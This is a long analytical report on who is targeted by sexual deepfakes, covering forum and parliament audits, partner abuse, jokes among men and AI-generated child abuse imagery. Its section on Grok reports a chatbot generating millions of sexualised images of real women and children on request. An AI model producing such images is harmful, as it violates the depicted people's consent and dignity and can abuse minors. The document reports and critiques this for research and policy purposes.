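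The comparison with 4.7% exaggerates the change. Earlier researchers studied a site that allowed only celebrity targets, while the 4chan board had no such rule, so some of the difference comes from studying a different site. The software also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on 88 of 100 test images. Even if every error had mislabeled a celebrity as an ordinary person, the true share of non-celebrities would still be about 44%. Ordinary people are clearly a large share of the targets, but these figures don't show how quickly that share has grown.

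Cui and colleagues give three reasons why earlier research missed victims who weren't celebrities, which they call visibility biases. First, abuse of celebrities is concentrated on a few people. The 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of the celebrity material, while each non-celebrity appeared in only a few items, so no single case stood out. Second, pictures of celebrities spread further. One celebrity appeared in 38 threads, but pictures of ordinary people rarely left the thread where someone first posted them, and the victims may never have known about them. Third, the press reports on famous victims, who also have more money and support to respond, while ordinary victims may keep quiet to protect their privacy.

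Forum rules can strengthen these biases. One of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied accepts sexual deepfakes only of people who meet its criteria for fame. A researcher who sampled that forum would find hardly any deepfakes of schoolteachers or shop assistants, even if men often made them elsewhere.

The 4chan study does not report the gender of the non-celebrities. The 98.6% figure describes models of celebrities, not the 24,105 images and videos, so it shouldn't be applied to everyone depicted on the board. The makers' rules suggest that most of the non-celebrity victims were women too. One maker asked for "pretty, young, women", and another wanted to know who "the girl" was to the requester. But men also make sexual pictures of male friends as jokes, and we don't know how many of those reached the board.

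The study also goes too far in concluding that users mainly target people in their own social circles, because the software could only tell whether someone was famous. It would count both a user's sister-in-law and a stranger whose holiday photos he found online as non-celebrities. Some makers did ask for the victim's name and her relationship to the requester, which shows that they expected some targets to be acquaintances. Supplying those details also makes the abuse worse by attaching a real name to the picture.

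The rules also provide some of the limited evidence about race. One maker accepted only requests for ordinary people who were Asian. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) lists the most popular add-on models on a large repository, and two near the top, one with about 194,000 downloads, carry tags for Asian women. These two models seem to produce a general type of face rather than a particular person, so their popularity is evidence of what users like to look at. Neither finding shows what share of victims are Asian or whether Asian women face more risk than other women.

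### The Grok episode

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made by Grok, his company's chatbot. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account there to alter a photograph and post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted about 312,000 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, as users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

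The best-known estimate of the damage is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made over 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 as sexualised and applied that proportion to a total of about 4.6 million:

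12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

With a random sample this large, chance would change the estimate by only about 30,000 either way, so the definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The group counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The person did not have to be real or to have refused consent, so Musk's picture of himself would have counted. Three million is a reasonable estimate of sexualised images, but it is too high for sexual deepfakes made without consent. The number of victims is lower still, since users could make many pictures of the same woman.

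Two other analyses suggest how many of the images showed women. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of all Grok's posts, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. Multiplying these percentages gives about 43% of all images, close to Conger and colleagues' estimate.

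Neither analysis established how many of the women were real. In a smaller study described by the Guardian, a doctoral researcher in Dublin read about 500 posts and found that nearly three quarters were requests for images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, without their consent. Some users made the request in reply to a selfie the woman had posted, so she could find the altered picture directly underneath.

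The craze began with a joke picture of a man, and both men and women could use the chatbot. Although users could have mainly depicted other men, they mainly depicted women, which suggests that their preferences produced much of the imbalance, even if the software contributed. Still, up to a fifth of the people in minimal clothing in the AI Forensics sample were not women, a much larger share than in collections of ready-made models. Jokes among men may account for some of them. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images, so celebrities were not the main targets.

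On 8 January X began letting only paying users create images through Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week the company said it would block requests to the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. These restrictions did not distinguish between kinds of victim and did not need to. But Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, where an outside researcher could not have counted it.

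### Two audits of European parliaments

Collections of images show who the victims are, but not what share of a group they make up. Researchers can calculate that share for parliaments, which publish complete lists of their members. In July 2026 the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. The websites were known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures, or candid images of women in public life, such as photographs taken up their skirts. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reported in September that the search found 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men.

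Shultz then adjusted for age, seniority, political leaning, national law, and migration background as inferred from names. This lowered the ratio of women's odds of exposure to men's only from about 35 to about 33, so these factors explain very little of the gap. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and for rare events they are almost the same as ordinary risk. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only nine men. A rough calculation from the raw counts gives a plausible range of about 18 to 68.

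Shultz counted politicians who were "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, so not all of these 147 appeared in one. The count has six categories, the clearest being an image or video still online. Two categories covered pages that named a member next to a link to a nudification tool, with or without pictures to use. Two more covered search records, with or without a live page or a request about the member. The last covered websites that the authorities had shut down. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that the researchers found fake sexual images or videos directly in 38 cases, about a quarter of the total.

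In late September the same think tank searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46 women and four men were affected, about one in six of the women and one in a hundred of the men. The results show how much the broader total depends on indirect evidence.

| What the search found | Number of MEPs |
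|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery still online | 8 |
| A page with the MEP's biography or portrait and a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| A live page, source pictures or a forum request naming the MEP | 11 |
| A search record whose content has gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search record from a website that has closed, for example after a police seizure | 26 |

The rows add up to more than 50 because an MEP can be in several of them. The fourth row is the weakest evidence because a website operator may put a politician's name on an empty page to attract visitors from search engines. The politician may still be hurt by having her name in those search results, even if nobody has made a picture of her.

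All eight MEPs in the first row were women. If male and female MEPs had been equally likely to appear there, the chance of all eight being women would have been about one in 2,000, given how many women sit in the parliament. These eight cases are better evidence for the imbalance than the larger total, despite their small number, because they don't rely on empty search records.

The choice of websites could have tilted both audits. A site devoted to candid pictures of women can produce a result for a female politician but hardly ever for a male one. If half of the 138 women in the national audit appeared only on such sites, removing them would leave 69, and women would still be about 16 times as likely as men to appear. The gap would disappear only if about 134 of the 138 results were false or irrelevant. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search records with no content that the researchers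 could find, so at most one of the 38 politicians found in actual images could have been a man. The candid-image sites may have made the ratio too large, but they can't explain the whole difference.

The choice of the other sites may be a bigger problem, because people who compile lists of abusive websites have mostly looked for abuse of women. Fake sexual pictures of a male minister might circulate as ridicule on social media, or on pornographic sites for gay men that are missing from those lists. The audits therefore give good evidence about the sites they covered but weaker evidence about sexual deepfakes of politicians overall.

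The search could also confuse politicians with pornographic performers who share their names. Shultz tested it with 100 invented names and got no results except for seven that happened to match real performers. That is almost the same as the rate for female politicians, so the findings depend a good deal on how many politicians share a name with a performer. Any such matches left in the results would probably have added more women than men. The risk of a false match is small when a page includes the politician's portrait and biography, and greater when only a search record remains.

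An earlier American audit found a similar imbalance. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, found more than 35,000 mentions of deepfakes depicting 25 women and one man in Congress. The figure counts mentions rather than separate images, but so uneven a split between women and men is hard to explain by chance.

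### Fame and political intimidation

Among the women in the national audit, ministers and party leaders were more likely than backbenchers to appear in sexual deepfakes. This could be because powerful women attract hostility, or because they are famous and men make sexual pictures of famous women. The motive matters to anyone trying to protect them, because a man who collects pictures of well-known women may never want the politician to see them, while someone who wants to drive her out of politics needs her or her voters to know they exist.

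Some cases show clear evidence of political hostility. Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, reports that Emma Fourreau, a left-wing French MEP, complained in July that political opponents' accounts had manipulated her image with AI. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, published one of the fake pictures of herself in lingerie that were circulating online and accused an "opponent" of passing them off as real. She wrote that she could defend herself but many others could not. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Giorgia Meloni warns of 'dangerous' deepfakes* traced the pictures to a Facebook user in Naples with 2,300 followers.

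Many politicians and researchers think the abuse in general is meant to intimidate. Rochel quotes an open letter in which 119 MEPs said its purpose was to humiliate women and control their bodies. Shultz and colleagues write that the aim is to silence women and push them out of public roles. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) describes gendered disinformation as a strategy to silence women, and says that women in visible public roles face more sexualised attacks meant to damage their credibility.

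The audits can't confirm this, because a search for names doesn't show why anyone made a picture. Some of their results point to a commercial motive instead. The operator of a page that puts a politician's portrait next to a nudification tool may only want customers and know nothing about her views. Shultz and colleagues also found victims in all the major party groups. That makes a campaign by one political side less likely, but it fits both people who collect pictures of famous women and men who resent any woman in power. It would help to know whether new images appear soon after a speech or during an election, and whether their captions mention politics.

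A deepfake can frighten a woman out of public life even if its maker didn't intend to. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women in politics who had suffered digital violence had considered giving up political work completely. Digital violence includes threats and insults as well as deepfakes, so the figure doesn't measure how many would leave because of a deepfake.

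Women outside parliament face similar pressure. Free Press Unlimited, a Dutch press freedom group, easily found websites with explicit deepfakes of 13 Dutch women, including journalists. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, surveyed women journalists, activists and human rights defenders for its 2025 report *Tipping Point*. Of the respondents, 70% had experienced online violence connected to their work, and 41% linked it to harm offline. Nearly one in four reported abuse that involved AI, but this includes other kinds of manipulated content, so the share who were victims of sexual deepfakes will be smaller. The survey was not designed to compare these women with men in the same jobs.

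Evidence about religion comes mostly from individual cases. In 2018 the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who is Muslim and a prominent critic of the country's Hindu nationalist government, found a pornographic video with her face spreading online. She had recently spoken on international television about the rape and murder of a Muslim girl in Kashmir. Ayyub believed the video was meant to silence her and later wrote that she had begun to censor herself. Her attackers may have chosen her because of her religion, her reporting or her sex, and very likely because of all three, so a count that recorded her only as a woman or only as a journalist would miss part of the reason.

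The parliamentary audits also leave out some of the women whom intimidation affects most. They covered sitting members, so a woman who resigned after such an attack would not appear in the next audit, and neither would a woman who never stood for election. The 119 MEPs wrote that any young woman considering a political career now has to take into account that this could happen to her.

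## Revenge, control and jokes between adults who know each other

Jesse told Flynn and colleagues that he had considered uploading sexual deepfakes of his former partner to pornographic websites to damage her career. Instead he sent them to WhatsApp groups of people she knew, some with as many as 50 members. A researcher might have counted her as a victim if he had used the websites, but searching abusive websites for politicians' names would never uncover what he did.

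Men who take revenge on a former partner and men who make sexual deepfakes of male friends as a joke both rely on what they know about the victim. Both can do all the damage they want without publishing anything.

### What a former partner already has

*Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on police investigations, analyses an invented case in which Mallory makes a sexual video of a former partner, Alice, from her ordinary photographs and publishes it. The paper notes that the maker of such a video is harder to identify than the maker of a real one. Only a few people could have taken or received a real bedroom picture, but almost anyone could have altered a holiday photo from a public page. Eugene, who put fakes of his former boyfriend on dating apps, took the source pictures from Facebook and avoided any "that could be traced to me".

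Investigators may still find the source photographs or a copy of the video on Mallory's phone, but they need a reason to search it. When Talia, one of the victims in the Australian interviews, called the police, they told her to delete the photo, which could have destroyed evidence. British police forces are receiving more reports of intimate image abuse but charging few suspects, according to Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, written for the domestic abuse charity Refuge. That research covers intimate images in general, so it doesn't show whether the police do better or worse with fakes.

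A former partner also knows whom to send the picture to. The best account of how abusers use such knowledge predates AI image generators. For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) held focus groups in New York with 39 women who had survived partner abuse, and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors. Some abusers had copied the victim's contacts so they could still reach her friends and family if she changed her number. They sent intimate images to relatives, colleagues or classmates, and sometimes passed off pictures of other people as the victim. Abusers who used other people's pictures already had the motive and the audience for a sexual deepfake, which would have looked more like the victim.

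Eugene chose his audience just as carefully. Two of the three dating apps he used serve mainly gay and bisexual men, so the fakes reached people his former boyfriend might have wanted to meet. He kept the pictures in private folders and opened them to anyone who contacted the profile. An outside researcher searching for sexual deepfakes would not have seen them without contacting it first.

Fake profiles can also put the victim in physical danger. A case manager told Freed and colleagues about a woman whose abuser had advertised her online for sex. More than 25 people then rang her doorbell each night. The case didn't involve a deepfake, but a convincing one could make such an advertisement more believable, and a former partner usually knows the victim's address.

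Closeness can make a fake more believable too. After Zara turned down a friend who was romantically interested in her, he threatened to make fake naked pictures of her and tell people she had sent them to him. People who knew they were friends might have believed him, though the same claim from a stranger would sound absurd. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), a second article on the same interviews, describes victims' worry about whether others would think the images were real, and the burden of having to prove they were not.

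### Control without publication

Jesse and Eugene acted after a relationship had ended, but an abuser can also use a deepfake to keep one going. Survivors and professionals in New York described partners who threatened to expose intimate images if the victim left or went to the police, and who carried out the threat as punishment if she did. With AI, a partner who has never had an intimate picture of her can make the same threat, and she can't be sure he won't carry it out.

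Eight of the fifteen victims in the Australian interviews had received a threat to create a sexual deepfake, and seven had received a threat to share one. Hedrih reports that 0.3% of the 7,231 adults in Umbach's survey said they had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. That is only about 22 people, and some may have been blackmailers who had never met their victims. But searching for images could not have detected any of these threats.

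Sometimes an intimate deepfake exists for months before anyone else sees it. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, a release from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), describes a scenario that its survey asked the public to judge, in which someone makes an intimate deepfake of a partner, tells the partner about it, and shares it after an argument. If the partner never agreed to it, the abuse begins when the maker creates the image. Once the partner knows about the image, it could influence every later argument, even if neither of them mentions it.

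Threats between partners can also be hard for outsiders to recognise. An attorney in the New York study described abusers who posted messages in code that only the victim would recognise as a threat. An abuser might also threaten his wife by posting an ordinary photograph of her after showing her the fake he made from it. A moderator who saw only the photograph would have no reason to consider it a threat.

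### Sexual deepfakes as jokes between men

Luca's stag-party pictures showed his friends in sexual acts with other men. He already had photographs of the groom, a group chat full of people who knew the groom, and a good idea of what they would laugh at. Luca probably meant the groom to see the pictures, whereas a man collecting deepfakes of an actress may hope she never finds out.

The joke depended on the idea that it is embarrassing for a man to have sex with men. Idris relied on the same idea when he depicted a friend whom others were teasing for seeming gay. Flynn and colleagues connect both cases to research on masculinity that describes men gaining status by dominating others whom they treat as weak or feminine. They also suggest that some men take part to avoid becoming the next target. This is plausible, and Luca spoke of pressure to perform for the group, but none of the quoted offenders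 said he feared being depicted himself.

Idris distinguished between harmful deepfakes, which are malicious, realistic and shared to ruin a reputation, and harmless ones, which are "clearly done as a joke". The distinction is partly right, since a crude picture that a group of close friends all know is fake is less likely to cost a man his job than a realistic one sent to his employer. But Idris could not be sure that the picture would stay in the group, or that people outside it would know it was a joke. He also may not have known whether his friend was gay. If the friend was gay and had not told his family, the joke could have revealed it to them. Freed and colleagues list the exposure of a victim's sexual orientation among the harms that abusive partners inflict deliberately, and a friend could do the same by accident.

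We know about these jokes almost entirely from the men who made them. The researchers did not interview Luca's grooms or Idris's friend, who may have laughed, pretended to laugh, or stopped seeing the group. Other people may also be slow to take such a victim seriously. Lazard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged sexual deepfakes more leniently when they depicted a man. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, also studied how judgments vary with the target's identity and relationship to the maker, and with how the image is used. A man who expects others to call the abuse banter has little reason to report it, so complaints probably undercount it even more than they undercount revenge.

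Public searches miss most sexual deepfakes shared as jokes between friends, because the pictures stay in group chats. Many people in Umbach's survey admitted sharing sexual deepfakes of men, but the published summary doesn't show how many of those men were the sharer's friends, or how many of the pictures implied that the men were gay.

### Rates for fakes and rates for real images

Surveys of image-based sexual abuse in general are larger and older than surveys of deepfakes. Powell, Scott and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,109 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, and 37.7% reported experiencing it at least once since age 16. Sexuality, age, disability and online dating were among the factors that predicted who had been a victim. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, also found higher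 rates among LGBTQ+ respondents.

LGBTQ+ adults may also be more exposed to deepfakes, since the same partners and acquaintances could be responsible for both deepfakes and the abuse of real images. However, the gap between LGBTQ+ and other adults could be smaller for deepfakes. Some of the higher risk from real images may come from differences in how often people send intimate pictures or use dating apps, and an offender can make a fake of someone who has done neither. The gap could also be larger, if many offenders use deepfakes to expose or mock people for being gay.

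The deepfake evidence can't yet show whether sexuality or gender identity affects a person's risk. Five of the fifteen victims in the Australian interviews were gay, lesbian or bisexual, but the researchers recruited people for their experiences, not to estimate a rate. None of the participants was transgender or non-binary. Lazard and colleagues found that studies of deepfake victims rarely consider how sexuality combines with gender, so even a well-designed survey of women may not show whether lesbian and bisexual women face a different risk.

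Estimates of the share of adults who have been victims of sexual deepfakes range from about 1.8% to 14.1%, according to Flynn and colleagues' second article. Much of that gap may come from how the questions were worded. The highest figure matches the survey by Powell and colleagues, in which just over 14% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. A respondent whose former boyfriend had crudely pasted her face onto another body could have answered yes. Lazard and colleagues note that, among the 75 people interviewed for the wider project, those who discussed altered images talked about Photoshop. The 14.1% is a reasonable estimate for altered images of every kind, but a poor one for images made with AI.

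A bigger survey with better questions would help, but probably not enough to study small groups. About one in eight of Umbach's respondents, or roughly 900 people, identified as LGBTQ+. If 3% of them had been victims of a sexual deepfake, the survey would include about 27 victims. Grouping those victims by whether the perpetrator was a partner, friend, date or stranger would leave only a handful in each group, and perhaps one or two of the 27 would be transgender. Researchers who want to know whether former partners target gay men more often than straight men would need to recruit many more LGBTQ+ people than a general survey does.

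### The partner as an adversary

Computer security researchers have noticed that their field neglected people who attack someone they know. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 academic papers on smart home security. The papers covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but almost entirely left out violent partners. The only paper that explicitly discussed partner violence dismissed the risk and left potential victims to protect themselves, according to *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021).

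The omission matters because most security systems try to distinguish an authorised user from an intruder by checking a password or a personal detail, such as the name of a first pet. A husband may know both, and he may have set up the account himself. Slupska and Tanczer compare him to what companies call an insider threat, an employee who misuses legitimate access, and point out that researchers had almost always imagined the insider at an office. Freed and colleagues call him a "UI-bound adversary" because he has no special technical skill and does harm through the same user interface as everyone else.

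Slupska and Tanczer illustrate this with an imaginary smart lock. The person who installs it becomes the "owner" and can see when everyone comes and goes, or cancel a "guest's" access. If an abusive man is the owner, he can monitor his wife and lock her out without breaking any of the product's rules. If she is the owner, she can remove his account, but this may provoke him to violence. The lock may still be excellent at keeping out burglars and may get full marks in a conventional test.

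*Threat Me Right* (2025) gives a broader reason why the usual tools fail. They are designed to find threats to a system, but an abusive partner threatens another user, often by using the system as its designers intended. Defences also have to change. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) contrasts software patches, which work against ordinary attackers, with security clinics, where advisers help victims of partner abuse check their own devices and accounts. Some researchers have considered abusive partners, but *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) still finds that in studies of medical devices, the assumed attacker is usually a criminal hacking group and rarely a partner in the same house.

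Most of this research concerns phones, accounts and household devices, so it applies only partly to deepfakes. A former partner who already has the photographs doesn't need to break into anything, so changing passwords won't stop him. Blocking him won't keep him from writing to his victim's mother. At least 16 participants in the New York study said that victims often felt they had to close all their social media accounts, and even then the abuser could keep posting about them. Friends have many of the same advantages, which is why Levy and Schneier include close friendships in their account of intimate threats.

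Removal services have a similar limit. Since 2015 the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline has reported about 450,000 intimate images for removal, and 90% have come down. But removal would do little for Jesse's former partner, because the people in those WhatsApp groups have already seen what was shared.

An image generator that refuses every sexual picture of a real person stops a husband as well as a stranger, but if it makes exceptions for people who have consented, the husband has an advantage over the stranger. He can lie if the company asks him to confirm that his wife agrees, and if it sends a code to her phone instead, he may be able to pick up the phone and read it. In one survey that Levy and Schneier cite, 31% of participants admitted looking through someone else's phone without permission in the previous year.

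Freed and colleagues recommend that designers review new products specifically for how an abusive partner might use them. A company that handles complaints about images might begin such a review with its reporting form. A victim needs room to explain, for example, that the man who posted an innocent-looking photograph is her former husband, and that he has already shown her what he made from it.

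## Children targeted by adults and by classmates

In autumn 2025, AI-generated nude images of pupils spread through a middle school in Louisiana. PBS's *AP report* (2026) recounts that two boys eventually faced charges, but by then the school had expelled one of the victims for starting a fight. Boys who do this know their victims, and so does their audience, as is also true of men who depict their friends or former partners. An adult with a sexual interest in children may never have met the child, and may want pictures only for himself or for other adults online. The law may class both as child sexual abuse material, but the two offenders endanger different children, and different people can stop them.

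### Adults who make and collect images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. According to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the number of still images therefore fell from about 7,000 to 4,586.

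The number of still images has since risen again. bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) gives a figure of 6,310 for the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. A comparison with 2024 would look less dramatic, but if the second half of 2026 matches the first, the 2026 total will be well above both earlier years.

AI-generated images were only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true share may be higher. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim in it. When they don't know the child, they may count some synthetic images as photographs.

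Girls appeared in 97% of AI-generated child sexual abuse images in 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 98% for the first half of 2026, among images where analysts had recorded age and sex. Among abuse images of all kinds over two years, the share was 76%, according to the IWF's *Violence Against Women & Girls*. These figures count images rather than children, and the IWF warns that some children appear repeatedly and that some offenders make large sets of pictures of one child. A single prolific offender could distort one year's figures, but is unlikely to explain why the share of girls has stayed at 97% or 98% since 2024.

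The largest age group in the AI-generated images, at 44%, appeared to be seven to ten, while the largest in other abuse images is 11 to 13. The difference could reflect what offenders want, but the IWF suggests that some image generators may depict younger children more easily.

Some of the girls are survivors of earlier abuse. The IWF found subscription sites where customers could generate images of particular children, some of them known victims. Offenders may choose a survivor because her pictures already circulate among them, much as users of public websites depict an actress because someone has made an AI model of her. Even if police rescued her years ago, she can do nothing now to make herself a less likely target.

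Other adults choose children they know, and IWF analysts have seen offenders discuss making images of these children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) also describes offenders who use innocent photographs from social media. The paper draws on a theory by the psychologist Michael Seto, which separates what motivates an offender from what makes it easier for him to act. Sexual interest in children is an important motive but not the only one, and the people who run the subscription sites may only want money. Access to a child and a lack of supervision also affect whether someone offends, but an adult with an image generator no longer needs that access.

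### Images made by classmates

In October 2023 Dorota Mani learned that AI-generated nude images of her daughter Francesca and other girls were circulating at their school in Westfield, New Jersey. A few months later, a school district in Beverly Hills expelled five middle school pupils for making and sharing explicit deepfakes of female classmates (Education Week, 2024). An investigation by WIRED and Indicator found publicly reported incidents at about 90 schools in at least 28 countries since 2023, with more than 600 victims (summarised in Financial Radars, *Deepfake Nudes Just Keep Getting Worse for Schools*, 2026). Boys were responsible for most of the incidents. The average is about seven victims per school, although reporters are more likely to hear about an incident that affects a whole class than one that affects a single girl.

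Surveys suggest that most cases never reach the news. In a 2026 Teacher Tapp poll of teachers in England, 23% of secondary teachers and 3% of primary teachers knew of a pupil at their school who had used AI to make a sexual image or video of another pupil, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*. These percentages don't show how many pupils were involved, because many teachers at one school may know about the same incident.

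An earlier American survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a research and advocacy group, found that 40% of students and 29% of teachers knew of a deepfake, sexual or not, of someone connected with their school. EdCal's *Survey* adds that girls and LGBTQ+ students were the most likely victims of sexual images, real or fake.

Teenagers' own admissions are also hard to interpret. Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 17. CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material* reports that 11% of boys and 4% of girls said they had made AI pornography. Some of it may have depicted the teenager who made it or no real person, so the share of boys who have abused a classmate may be lower than 11%.

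Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research by Thorn, an American child-safety organisation where Portnoff works, which found that some adolescents make these images of their peers for reasons including arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying. A boy may therefore have a sexual motive, as an adult offender does, but a 14-year-old's attraction to a girl in his class does not imply an attraction to children in general. He poses a risk to girls he knows, but this is not grounds to infer that he is a danger to a seven-year-old.

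### The Australian figure of one in 25

Cubitt, Logos and colleagues surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026 for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026). They asked respondents whether anyone had shared sexual images of them without consent, and whether an adult had ever asked them online to talk about sex or send sexual images. They then asked those who said yes whether AI had been involved. They also asked about friends' experiences.

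The best-known result is that one in 25, or 3.9%, had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI. But this figure includes respondents who only had a friend with such an experience. If one girl tells ten friends what happened to her, all ten can be counted. The rate for respondents themselves follows from two other results. Of the whole sample, 14.9% had been victims of one or both kinds of abuse, and by coincidence 14.9% of those victims said AI was involved:

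0.149 × 0.149 ≈ 0.022

That is about one in 45. Even this figure covers more than sexual deepfakes, because the researchers' definition of AI included altered voices and chatbots.

Cubitt and colleagues also conclude that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targeted boys. Among victims, 26.6% of boys said AI was involved, compared with 9.0% of girls. But girls were more likely to be victims, so these percentages exaggerate the difference in risk. This is clear in the results for image sharing, the category closest to sexual deepfakes.

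| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shared sexual images of them without consent | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Share of those victims who said AI was involved | 37.5% | 19.7% |
| Resulting share of all boys or girls surveyed | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The last row represents about 18 boys and 13 girls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap is wider for requests from adults, at about 15 boys and 4 girls. Some of the requests to boys may have come from strangers who wanted money, since financial extortion mostly targets boys. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that classmates make more sexual deepfakes of boys than of girls. It can't show whether they do, because it had no question about who had shared the images.

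Victims tended to know other victims. Among respondents whose friend had an experience involving AI, 29.6% had also had one, although the margin of error runs from about 16% to 44%. This could be because one pupil often depicts several girls in the same group. It could also be because friends use the same apps, where the same stranger may contact them, or because victims are more likely than other teenagers to hear about a friend's abuse.

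### How often the offender is young

Many of the offenders are known in a much larger set of cases, though it covers image abuse in general and does not separate out AI. Finkelhor, Colburn and colleagues (2026), in *Youth-Produced Images Are the Majority of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, asked Americans aged 18 to 28 about abuse before they turned 18. The 2,083 people who reported it described 3,254 episodes that involved an actual image. Another young person was responsible in 30% of the episodes and an adult in 29%. In most of the rest, the victim did not know the offender's age or identity.

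Even when the offender was an adult, the victim knew him offline in 59% of episodes, for example as a friend or dating partner. For young offenders, this share is two thirds in the article's text but nearly nine tenths when calculated from the percentages in its table. With either figure, a threat model that covered only unknown adults on the internet would miss most of the offenders whom these victims could identify.

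In the study, the category closest to deepfake abuse is probably images taken or made without the victim's permission, which the researchers intended to include edited photographs. Young people were responsible for 46% of these episodes and adults for about 28%. By contrast, the victim did not know who the offender was in 55% of the episodes that involved a threat to share an image.

We can't apply these percentages directly to AI. Some episodes happened up to 15 years before the survey, which ended in April 2024. The researchers also recruited through social media advertisements and favoured people who said they might send a sexual picture or be asked for one. This probably helps explain why victims had produced the image themselves in 74% of episodes. AI also puts young people who never send such pictures at risk.

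A survey of victims also misses children who never find out they were victims. Finkelhor and colleagues sort adult offenders into those who record their own abuse of a child, those who coerce a child into making images, and those who groom a child into making them. A man who alters the school photograph of a child he doesn't know and keeps the result fits none of these categories, and the child could not report him. The researchers acknowledge that AI-generated images may need a separate category.

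### Whether fully synthetic images have a victim

Some AI-generated images depict no identifiable child. In 2018, before today's image generators existed, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri considered whether fictional or computer-generated material of this kind might be acceptable. The argument is that making and viewing it may not be wrong in itself if its production involves no real child, and that it might even prevent abuse if some people used it instead of harming a child.

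Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that real children are involved more often than this argument assumes. Offenders use AI to depict survivors and other identifiable children, who are plainly victims. Researchers have also found links to abuse images in a large dataset that developers used to train image generators. A survivor could reasonably object to having her abuse used in this way, even if nobody could recognise her in the results. This objection would not apply to a generator trained without such images, so it does not defeat the argument in every case.

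The claim that synthetic material prevents abuse has little support. Some studies of whole populations found fewer sexual offences where pornography was easier to obtain, but many other things differed between the places and periods they compared. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which people who viewed abuse material more often were also more likely to seek contact with children. This doesn't prove the viewing caused them to seek contact, because people already inclined to abuse children may also view more of the material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that anyone who calls the material harmless should have to produce strong evidence. This seems right, since children would be harmed if the claim were wrong. They leave open whether some carefully controlled material that could not depict real children might help certain people avoid offending.

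Realistic images can also harm children they do not depict by delaying their rescue, regardless of how viewers behave. Police who find such an image have to work out whether it shows a child who needs rescuing. If they spend a week looking for a child who does not exist, a real child may wait a week longer for help. Researchers who count victims should record whether each image depicts an identifiable child, but developers can refuse every request without determining this.

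None of this helps a boy who makes an AI nude of a classmate, because the classmate is always a victim. Yet in the Common Sense Media survey, 23% of teenagers said AI nudes were less harmful than real ones "because no one gets hurt".

### Stopping an adult and stopping a classmate

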